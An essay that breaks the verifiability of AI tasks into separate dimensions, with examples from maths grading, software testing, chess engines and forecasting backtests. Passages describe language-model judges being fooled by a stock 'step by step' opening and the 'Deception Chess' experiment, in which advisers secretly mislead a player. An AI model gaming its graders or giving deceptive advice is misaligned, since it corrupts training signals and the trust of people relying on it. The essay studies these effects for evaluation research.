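# Whether the dimensions of verifiability put domains in one order

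## What verifiability means and how it is graded

In work on artificial intelligence, verifiability is how easily someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. People in the field often rank whole domains by it, with formal proof at the top, software somewhere below, and open-ended judgement, such as business strategy or literary criticism, at the bottom. Ranking them this way treats verifiability as a single quantity. It may instead combine several properties, as athletic ability combines speed and endurance, and the order of domains may change with the property measured.

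A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the single scale by listing ways of checking an AI system's work in order of reliability. Compilation comes first, rated "deterministic", and human review comes last, rated "gold standard". Both ratings are defensible, but the first is about consistency and the second is about coverage. A compiler returns the same verdict every time but confirms little more than that the program builds, while an expert reviewer can check most of what the customer cares about but may judge the same work differently from one day to the next.

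Verifiability became a prominent subject because of a training method. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. For language models, the reward had usually come from a second model that imitates human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces that second model with a fixed procedure. The procedure might, for example, compare the answer with a key and give a set reward for a match and nothing otherwise. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), large-scale training of this kind leads models to reason at greater length and makes them substantially better at complex problems. Because the method needs an automatic check, people began to ask which fields have one.

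### Domains, tasks, outputs and checks

A domain is a field of work, such as mathematics. A task is a particular job in that field, such as proving a given theorem, and an output is whatever a person or machine submits for the task. A check is a procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict on it. Each check is meant to test a criterion, which is a stated condition such as "the final answer equals 1/3".

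Verifiability has a definite grade only for a particular check, because one domain can have many checks. Mathematics has answer keys, which cover only the last line of a solution; referees, who read the argument; and proof checkers such as Lean, a program that takes a proof written as code and confirms that each step obeys the rules of logic. The choice of check can change how capable a model appears. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents test sets at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad for two of these kinds of grading. GPT-5 got 65.6% of 400 short-answer problems right, but earned 20.0% of the points on 30 advanced problems where experts graded the whole proof. The sets contain different problems, so some of the gap is due to difficulty, and models have advanced since 2025. But regardless of the model, a short answer is often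 far easier to guess than to derive.

Even a single contest in one area of mathematics can span the whole range of verifiability. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten problems in number theory that drew 228 submissions in the summer of 2026. A computer can test the formulas numerically, mathematicians read the prose proofs, and entrants could add computer-algebra code or a Lean proof. The organisers place these forms of evidence on a "trust spectrum" that runs from numerical tests at the soft end, through computer algebra, to Lean at the hard end. Anyone who gives mathematics a single position on this scale has therefore implicitly chosen one of its checks.

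Classifications of tasks have the same problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable ones, which is useful as long as the check stays fixed. But people can change the check without changing the task. In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that grading a competition problem becomes trivial once the grader has the answer key, and that a good set of test cases does the same for many coding problems. Someone did the hard work of preparing the key or the tests in advance, and the problem is still as hard to solve as before.

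### The dimensions

The *soundness* of a check is how rarely it passes an output that fails the criterion, and its *completeness* is how rarely it rejects an output that meets the criterion. A railway ticket barrier is sound if it seldom lets through people without valid tickets, and complete if it seldom stops people who have them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a barrier that never opens is perfectly sound and one that never closes is perfectly complete.

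Luong and colleagues measured both for an automatic grader, a language model that compares a final answer with the answer key. It passed one of the 275 answers that human graders had marked wrong (0.4%) and rejected eight of the 525 they had marked right (1.5%). Simpler programs can reject correct answers much more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the key lists 1/3. It also cites an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that such a checker had rejected were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas completeness is measured as a share of the correct answers, and the two can differ widely when most answers are right or most are wrong.

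Cai and colleagues write the two errors as probabilities, where ρ₀ is the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ is the chance that it rejects a right one. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1, a right answer gets 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong answer gets ρ₀. A model in training can learn from the difference, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. Both errors reduce this difference equally, but adding them into a single measure of noise hides the different kinds of harm they do in practice. Rejecting correct work slows learning, while accepting bad work teaches the model whatever trick got that work accepted.

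A single score can also hide a trade between the two kinds of error. Sorani and colleagues compared three language models' verdicts on prose proofs with those of human experts, before and after giving the models a structured review procedure. False positives fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, while the share of cases in which a model was stricter than the expert rose from 13.9% to 18.0%. Overall agreement with the experts fell from 66.2% to 63.3%, even though the check improved for someone who mainly wants to keep false theorems out of the literature.

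Completeness and soundness have exact definitions in the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim through rounds of question and answer. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the standard ones. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any correct claim with certainty. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect claim with probability greater than some small δ. Suppose a model must convince such a verifier that its own answer is right, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The answer can be wrong in two cases: the verifier rejected it, which happens with probability at most ε, or the verifier wrongly accepted it, which happens with probability at most δ. The answer is therefore right with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. If δ is 1% and the model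 succeeds 95% of the time, at least 94% of its answers are correct.

The "no" in "no lying prover" means that the theorist's δ holds even against the output best designed to fool the check. An everyday error rate covers only the outputs the check has judged, so the two can differ enormously. Earlier studies that Cai and colleagues cite found that language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when the answer opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A judge may have a low error rate until a model learns to use such a phrase. Soundness measured as a frequency therefore always depends on the source of the outputs, and training changes that source.

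*Fidelity* is how much of what people want from the output the criterion captures. A driving test has limited fidelity because half an hour beside an examiner covers only part of what it takes to drive safely for forty years. Fidelity is separate from soundness, which is how well the verdict matches the criterion, so a check can be excellent on one and poor on the other. Lean is a clear example. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but that Lean cannot check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician had in mind. A person has to read the statement to check that.

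*Delay* is the time between producing an output and getting the verdict, however little work the check takes. A glance can show whether a gardener planted a sapling in the right spot, but only several years later. *Cost* is the labour, computing or money that one verdict takes, as when a house buyer pays a surveyor for a day. Spending more sometimes shortens delay, since three surveyors finish sooner than one, but it can't make the sapling grow faster. Engineers who measure both get different figures. In *Sherlock* (2025), a study of automated workflows, adding one check to one output multiplied the waiting time by up to 28.9 and the expense by up to 53.2.

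*Granularity* is whether the verdict applies to each part of the work or only to the whole. A teacher's verdict on a long division is fine-grained if she marks every line and coarse if she marks only the result. Even formal verification can be coarse. If a written proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a machine-checked proof that *c* follows from *a* doesn't show whether either written step is valid. *FaithSieve* (2026) calls this gap a locality mismatch.

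*Agreement* is how far competent judges give the same verdict on the same output. It is high when people measure a table with a tape measure, and it can be low when they judge cakes at a baking contest. Low agreement is typical of tasks that lack clear criteria, which some researchers call fuzzy, as opposed to crisp. A task can have many correct answers and still have high agreement. For example, a request for any prime number above a million has infinitely many correct answers, but mathematicians would agree on whether a given answer is correct.

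*Safety of checking* is whether someone can run the check, and the output can fail it, without serious harm. A householder can safely test a smoke alarm by pressing a button. Jumping with a parachute is a prompt, cheap and highly faithful test of it, but is too dangerous if the parachute may be faulty.

### What testers mean by "incomplete"

Software engineers often say that tests are incomplete, and what they are complaining about is poor soundness. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, call testing "inherently incomplete" on the ground that a finite set of inputs cannot certify what a program does on all the others. The practical result is that faulty programs pass. To a logician that is unsoundness. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace the term to logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments, and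 they call methods that depend on test coverage "unsound almost by definition". The account of developer-written tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) fits the logician's terms neatly: a correct patch must pass them, but a patch that passes need not be correct. A check of that description is complete and unsound. (Real test suites often fall short on completeness too, for instance when they demand a spelling mistake from the original program.)

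Testers call testing "incomplete" and logicians call it "unsound", and both are right because they apply the words to different claims. The testers mean the claim "this program has a fault". Testing is sound about that claim because a failing test normally exhibits a real fault, but incomplete because it leaves many faults unreported. According to Reid's notes, *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, a 2005 position paper by Patrice Godefroid, praises testing in these terms, for finding "sound bugs". The logicians mean the claim "this program is correct". Testing is complete but unsound about that claim, because a correct program normally passes but a faulty one can pass too.

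Bertrand Meyer, in *Communications of the ACM*, calls this duality and illustrates it with a bank that blocks a traveller's legitimate card payment. The system is incomplete for a bank that wants to stop fraud, but unsound for a customer who regards the card as a means of payment. Specifying the claim in advance resolves the ambiguity. If the claim is that an output meets its criterion, a test suite that passes faulty programs is unsound, whatever its users call it.

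Formal verification requires the same care, because the labels can apply to the specification, the formal statement of what a program should do. Ma and colleagues test each specification with a "completeness" attack, which tries to construct an incorrect program that still verifies. A successful attack reveals a failure of soundness in the sense above. Their "soundness" attack looks for a specification so strict that correct code may not verify, which is a failure of completeness.

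### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

The two best-known lists of what makes a task verifiable both come from essays about training. Wei lists five properties as the conditions behind "verifier's law", his prediction about AI progress. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists three properties of an environment in which a model can practise (quoted in Willison 2025). Some of these properties match the dimensions above only loosely.

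| Property | What it asks | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Wei: objective truth | Does everyone agree what good solutions are? | Agreement |
| Wei: fast to verify | Does the verdict on any solution take only seconds? | Delay |
| Wei: scalable to verify | Can many verdicts run at the same time? | Cost |
| Wei: low noise | How closely does the verdict track the quality of the solution? | Soundness, completeness and fidelity, merged |
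| Wei: continuous reward | Is it easy to rank many solutions to one problem? | None |
| Karpathy: resettable | Can a new attempt begin? | Safety of checking, in part |
| Karpathy: efficient | Is there room for a great many attempts? | Delay and cost, merged |
| Karpathy: rewardable | Does an automated process reward any given attempt? | Cost, in part |

Low noise, the fourth property in Wei's list, covers the most, because a check can fail it through random error or through measuring the wrong thing. For example, a spelling checker that never errs about spelling and a tired teacher who often misjudges the quality of an essay's argument would both score badly on it, since their verdicts correlate weakly with how good the essay is. Using a panel of teachers would help, because independent misjudgements tend to cancel, but rerunning the spelling checker would change nothing, because its problem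 is fidelity, meaning that it measures spelling rather than the quality of the essay.

Continuous reward means that a check can score solutions by degree, so that one ranks above another, while granularity means that it can assess the parts of a solution. A stopwatch can rank a hundred runners to the hundredth of a second without showing which strides were poor. Wei treats continuous reward as the least essential property, since most popular benchmarks are pass-or-fail and a trainer can average the results over many examples.

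Karpathy's conditions describe the environment in which a system practises more than the check that grades its attempts. An automated process that rewards the wrong attempts would still satisfy his third condition as he words it, so the conditions leave out soundness, completeness and fidelity. Resettability partly overlaps with safety of checking. An attempt that kills the patient is unsafe and also can't be repeated, but yesterday's weather can't be rerun either, even though a wrong forecast of it did no lasting harm.

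Neither list includes granularity. Fidelity appears only as part of Wei's "low noise", and safety of checking only as far as resettability implies it. Neither author separates soundness from completeness. Some of these omissions may be harmless when forecasting where training will work, since the gap 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ also combines the two errors. They are serious when deciding whether to rely on finished work.

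A later list, from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, pays more attention to fidelity. It names scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability is close to low cost. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects, which is fidelity. Robustness is whether the verdicts hold up when a stronger model looks for weaknesses, which is close to soundness in the theorist's demanding sense. According to the team, most existing checks achieve only two of the three. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust but cover only a thin layer of intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to game. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. If that is even roughly right, each of these checks is worst on a different property, so no single ranking of them can hold on all three properties.

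## Whole games and single moves in chess

Chess has one of the best checks of any activity when the output is a whole game. The rules define checkmate and every kind of draw, so a short program can determine the result as soon as the game ends. Checking takes almost no effort, competent arbiters agree on the result, and a loss hurts nobody. The weakness is granularity, because a typical game contains about eighty moves, forty by each player, and the check gives only one result for all of them.

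A game's result is a poor guide to the quality of individual moves. *Op1*, in which the free chess site Lichess announced a large new set of solved endings, gives examples from master play. In a 2001 game between Korchnoi and Ponomariov, White had a won position and did win, but only after several errors by both sides. In a 1976 game between Petrosian and Korchnoi, White had a won position but only drew. A check based only on the result gives White's errors in the 2001 game the same credit as White's good moves.

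### Exact values and where they run out

Calling a move an error requires a standard for judging moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) takes one from game theory. Every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. This is its minimax value, which is 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. A position's value is the highest among the positions reachable in one move if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. The exact value of a move is the value of the position it leads to, and a player errs by choosing a move that makes the value worse for their side.

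This definition is stricter than everyday chess usage in some ways and looser in others. A player who takes eighty moves to deliver a mate that was available in two has made no error, as long as the position stayed winning throughout. A player in a lost position cannot err, because no move can lower the position's value.

Computers find exact values by working backwards from finished games. They first mark every checkmate as lost for the side in check. They then mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When further passes add no new marks, the unmarked positions are draws. The result is an endgame tablebase, a file in which anyone can look up the value of a position. It is a nearly ideal check on moves because it is sound, complete, instant and fine-grained.

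However, it covers only the end of the game. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and the complete public tables stop at seven, counting both kings. Lichess puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 420 trillion and of eight-piece positions at about 38 quadrillion, roughly 90 times as many. The new tables hold about 500 trillion of the eight-piece positions, or 1.3%, and take up 63 tebibytes. They contain positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so the builders could skip most of the promotions that make other eight-piece endings take so much computation to solve. These positions make up roughly half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in play. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", although programmers are working on the tools. One estimate, in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece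 TB generator*, puts the largest files at about 5 terabytes each.

A move outside the tables can take decades to judge reliably. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that held the draw on move 66. The result of the game was known the same day, but according to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move drew.

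Even an exact value depends on the rules the table assumes. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes a position in the new tables that White or Black can win in 584 moves, but only by ignoring the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The table is correct by its own criterion, but that criterion has slightly less than full fidelity to tournament chess, so Lichess marks the values that the fifty-move rule might change.

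### Testing an engine without the right answers

Before the ending, players rely on engines, programs that search through possible continuations and estimate who stands better. The strongest engines play far better than any human, so no human can grade their estimates by looking at the board. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to catch some of the engines' mistakes.

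Their method compares answers to related questions. Suppose that whenever several inputs stand in a relation *P*, the true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. If the engine's answers to such inputs violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. The tester does not need to know any of the right answers, and does not learn which answer is wrong. For example, if two boards are mirror images with the colours swapped, *P* is "these are the same position from the mover's point of view" and *Q* is "the evaluations are equal".

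Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search:

- After a forced move, the only legal move in a position, the evaluation should not change, because the player had no choice.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing if there are no pawns and no castling rights, since only those give the board a direction.
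- Swapping the two sides' set-ups, with everything else adjusted to match, should also change nothing.
- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should leave the evaluation about the same, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 5 percentage points in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. In the main experiment, Leela examined 400 nodes, or positions in its search, before each evaluation. The table gives the share of tests in which two evaluations differed by more than the stated amount when they should have matched.

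| Rule | Tests | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The tests in the top and bottom rows differ in more than the rule, which may partly explain why Leela looks almost ninety times less consistent under rotation than under a swap of sides. The swapped positions came from master games, while the rotated ones were random boards with eight pieces and no pawns, which masters rarely reach. For each random board, the rotation test also recorded the largest gap across seven transformations, which gave a gap more chances to appear. The recommended-move and swapped-sides rows are a fairer comparison because both use positions from master games. Their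 rates of gaps above 0.1 still differ by a factor of 37. A probable reason is that the evaluation after the recommended move starts one move further on and can reach continuations that the earlier search missed.

A small gap between the evaluations of two equivalent boards, such as 0.3 and 0.4, mainly shows how noisy the estimate is. An exact value can only be 1, 0 or −1, so an evaluation of 0.3 already expresses uncertainty. Larger gaps expose real blunders. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White a mating attack.

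More search reduced the number of failures, but slowly. An eightfold increase in nodes, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the rule and the size of the gap. The relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. If that line continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

The failure rate also depended on how the positions were chosen. Fluri and colleagues replaced random search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards that produce the largest gaps, recombines them and makes small changes. Against Leela at 1,600 nodes, it found severe errors, with gaps above 0.5, in 0.2% to 0.5% of boards, up to ten times the 0.05% rate for random search. It found gaps above 0.1 about as often as random search did (about 3.7% against 3.8%) and gaps above 0.05 less often.

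Fluri and colleagues say their rules favour soundness, which in software testing means that nearly every violation is a real bug. As a test of the claim "these evaluations are right", the same rules are almost complete, because right evaluations nearly always pass, but very unsound, because many wrong ones can pass too. A program with no chess knowledge could pass all four rules perfectly by rating every position as exactly level. Passing therefore gives little reason to trust a move. The method needs no ground truth, so Fluri and colleagues could also use it on language models' forecasts and legal judgements.

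### How many games it takes to grade one move

A tester can also grade a move by whole-game results, given enough games. Suppose that from a certain position one move wins 51% of games and another wins 49%, with no draws. The tester plays *n* games with each move and compares the win rates. Each game is close to a coin toss, so each win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.71/√*n*. The gap of 2 percentage points equals two standard errors when 0.71/√*n* is 0.01, which gives *n* = 5,000 for each move, or 10,000 games in all.

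Even this is optimistic, because the measured gap will fall short of the true one about half the time, and a tester who insists on two standard errors will then miss a real difference. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 9,800 games for each move. The number of games needed also grows with the square of the precision, so a gap of 1 point needs four times as many as a gap of 2. Grading one player's forty moves, each against a single alternative, would take at least 400,000 games, all restarted from the right position. The underlying difficulty is dividing responsibility for a result among the actions that led to it, which researchers who train AI systems call credit assignment.

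A single game result carries little information. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user reports 50,000 games between the engine Stockfish and a version that could consult six-piece tablebases, which give perfect information about endings. The plain version scored 49.82%, which puts it 1.26 points behind on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, with a margin of error of 1.46. The tablebases may have helped slightly, but 50,000 games were not quite enough to rule out that they made no difference.

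Some moves matter far more than others. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (2026) measured how a weaker engine's results change when a strong engine advises it on a few moves per game. One intervention, timed by a simple threshold, raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.66. By the same arithmetic, fewer than a hundred games on each side would be enough to detect that 15-point gain. With a better rule for timing the help, one intervention raised the score to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.822. These figures reflect the benefit of good timing as much as the quality of any particular move, but they suggest that one or two decisions can determine the result of a game, and those decisions can't be identified from the result alone.

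### Whether engines have settled move quality

A chess player might object that, for practical purposes, engines have turned chess into a domain with a fine-grained check, because anyone can run an engine, see a number beside each move and learn within seconds where the game went wrong. Engines beat every human, and their numbers for mirrored positions almost always match.

Tests against tablebases give this view a good deal of support. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) gave both engines millions of endings with three to five pieces, for which tablebases give the exact value of each move. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. When the engines used only their neural networks, without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32%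 and 1.07%. The worst case was queen against rook in drawn positions, where Stockfish made mistakes 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%. A search of only 400 nodes sharply reduced mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it. They had set both engines to a rating of 2850, so these figures do not show the engines' full strength.

But success in small endings is weak evidence of accuracy in positions with twenty or thirty pieces, where no table exists to reveal the errors. The random boards that exposed Leela's errors in the rotation test had eight pieces and no pawns, so neither the seven-piece tables nor the new eight-piece ones cover them. Even a long search does not always correct a bad estimate. In a composed puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million nodes without finding a forced checkmate and gave the side that had it a winning chance of about 6%. It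 had spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move. Engines have improved since then, and composers design such puzzles to be hard, but the failure shows how an engine can miss a win by neglecting the move that starts it.

The objection is strongest for large errors and weak for close choices. If a player leaves a rook where the opponent can take it for nothing, there is little doubt about the engine's verdict. But with no draws, the 2-point difference in the worked example corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 on Leela's scale. In almost a fifth of the recommended-move tests, Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 when it played its own preferred move, so at that depth of search its evaluations are often too imprecise to measure such a small gap.

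Players also want to know a move's practical value, which is how well it will score against a particular fallible opponent. Neither an exact value nor an engine's estimate of it provides this. Two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, but one allows a simple exchange of pieces while the other forces the opponent to find the only saving reply ten times in a row. Their exact values are equal, yet the second is a much better try against most humans. A move with a higher exact value can also have a lower practical value. According to Lichess, the win that White missed in the 1976 game is tricky even with an engine's help, so a player short of time might score better with a plainer continuation. Players can check practical value by playing many games against that opponent, but the answer holds only for similar opponents.

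Chess engines learned to judge single moves largely from the results of many whole games. Leela follows the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from the results of a vast number of games against itself. Each result gave almost no information about any single move, but games were so inexpensive and easy to restart that the program could play enough of them for the averages to be informative. A machine can therefore learn which steps are good even in a domain with poor granularity, if the domain is strong enough on cost, delay and the freedom to try again.

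### Taking advice from stronger players

Someone who cannot grade a move may still be able to judge the advice behind it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes an experiment in which a player receives suggestions from a stronger adviser who may be trying to make the player lose. The best move sometimes looks bizarre to a human, so an honest adviser may have to choose moves that both are and look strong to win the player's trust, but a dishonest adviser can offer the same reassurances.

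Volunteers later played an informal version, reported in *Deception Chess*. A weak club-level player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer opponent. One adviser was honest and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose, but the player did not know which was which. The player won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

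The decisive misjudgement came on move 21. The honest adviser recommended an active queen move. A dishonest adviser privately thought this was the best move but made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, so the player chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped. The lie had saved White from a possible loss and made the liar look trustworthy. Later, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning ending, and the others rejected the suggestion as suspicious.

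The player gave a more encouraging account, saying that comparing suggested moves was much easier than thinking of them and that he played better than he would have alone. But the opponent was weak, and one of the deceivers admitted that he had spent most of the game building trust and ran out of time to betray it. The organiser arranged only one more game, in which a newcomer to chess followed bad advice, blundered and lost. Two games are far too few to show how often people can spot dishonest advice, but the first does show that a player can get a good result despite trusting the wrong person.

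### Long runs by AI agents

Fluri and colleagues mention autonomous assistants as a reason to look for faults in single decisions, and point out that such faults are hard to find in advance when a system is judged by its results in hindsight. An AI agent repairing a program might read dozens of files, run commands and make several edits before a test suite grades the finished program. If the program passes, a training method that rewards the whole run reinforces the edit that fixed the bug, but also the detours that contributed nothing and any careless step that did no damage. If the program fails, the agent can lose credit for fifty good steps because of one bad edit at the end.

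The remedies from chess transfer only partly to agents, which have no tablebase to look up the right next step. Testing a step over many runs can also take much longer. Each game in the 50,000-game test gave the engines ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, so it lasted perhaps half a minute. If an agent's run takes an hour, comparing two versions of one step over 5,000 runs each takes 10,000 hours, or more than a year on a single machine. Each run must also restart from an identical state, which is easy when the agent works on a copy of a program but impossible once it has sent an email to a customer.

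Consistency checks take less work because they can flag a doubtful step before the run is over. A tester could rename the files in a project, change nothing else, and ask the agent again how likely its planned edit is to work. The two estimates should match. The tester should compare estimates rather than edits, since two different edits may both be correct. A large gap would be a reason to stop and look at the step, but an agent that gave the same wrong estimate twice would pass the check.

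## Forecasts and checks that take years

A chess game has a result as soon as it ends. A forecast can be just as easy to check, but only once its date arrives. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a 2026 analysis of a tournament on its forecasting site, includes a question about the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026. After April, anyone could look up the answer, $4.103 a gallon, on a government website, but no amount of money could have settled the question in January. A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 can be as easy to check, but only after fourteen years.

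The delay before a forecast can be checked is also separate from the cost of producing it. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a forecast from superforecasters, the people with the best track records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Customers of both wait equally long to find out how good the forecast was.

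### Why one outcome proves little

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A simple check might pass any forecast that gave the actual outcome more than 50%. This check is unsound as a test of whether the probability is right, because a far too confident forecast of 99% will pass 70% of the time. It is also incomplete, because the correct forecast of 70% will fail 30% of the time. A single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

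Forecasters use scoring rules instead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

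The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for missing the true chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Some rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the score were the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, the expected score would be *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. When *q* is above one half, it falls as *p* rises, so someone who believed 70% would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

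Prizes can undo the incentive a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report honest probabilities. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a contest in 2023 about US politics in 2025, when either candidate seems equally likely to win the presidential election. An entrant could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. This would fail completely half the time, but it would otherwise score so well that it is much more likely to win the contest than honest probabilities are.

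### How many questions a record needs

Even with a proper scoring rule and honest entrants, it takes a long record to detect small differences in skill. Suppose every question in a set has a true chance of 0.7. Anna says 0.7 each time and Carl says 0.6. Anna's expected Brier score is 0.21 and Carl's is 0.22, a gap of 0.01.

On each question, Anna beats Carl by 0.07 if the event happens and loses to him by 0.13 if it doesn't, so Carl, the worse forecaster, wins 30% of the time. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, or about 0.092, so its average over *n* questions has a standard error of about 0.092/√*n*. The gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when *n* is 336. As with the chess moves, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about twice as many questions, roughly 660.

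These questions must also be independent. A hundred questions about one war may contain little more information than a handful, because a single surprise can decide most of them. Metaculus gives less weight to some questions in its bot tournament for this reason.

A check on forecasting is therefore sound only when it covers a long record. A good record is a reason to trust the next forecast of the same kind, but it does not verify that forecast. Asking many questions at once does not shorten the delay. A tester who puts 336 ten-year questions to an AI model today will still wait ten years for the results, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. People have tried several ways to get a verdict sooner.

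### Testing on past questions

The most common one is backtesting, which means asking a model to forecast, as of some past date, events whose outcomes the tester already knows. The tester gets scores at once and can repeat the exercise as often as they like. Hindustan Times describes this as an advantage AI companies have over any human forecaster, because they can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run the same questions again.

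The danger is leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model. Sometimes the choice of questions alone can cause it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Given a grading date in 2025, a model can rule out "yes" because she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one published set of test questions, they found that at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial given the date by which they had resolved. They propose using only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers.

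Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date. Others were old, but the search engine ranked them highly because of what happened later.

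The outcome may also have been in the model's training data. Testers usually guard against this by comparing the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this kind of comparison where memorisation was impossible. They took five leading models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, and kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale, about six times the gap between Anna and Carl. This was because their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months.

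Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores can't separate memorisation from this legitimate advantage. If a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, no matter how many of these events are tested.

Slight leakage can distort a score a great deal. In one model of the problem, a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and the Brier score, which is the square of the error, by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the forecast without a leak would have been 0.6 for an event that happened, for a score of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement a full leak would give.

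Outside information can solve the measurement problem. Forecasts based on legitimate knowledge should get worse gradually as events get further from the training data, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date measures the leakage near it. The tester can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the test events. Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison. These results are encouraging for backtesting, although the methods can miss small effects. The methods also wouldn't detect a problem with a question like the one about the Queen, which reveals its answer regardless of when the model's training ended.

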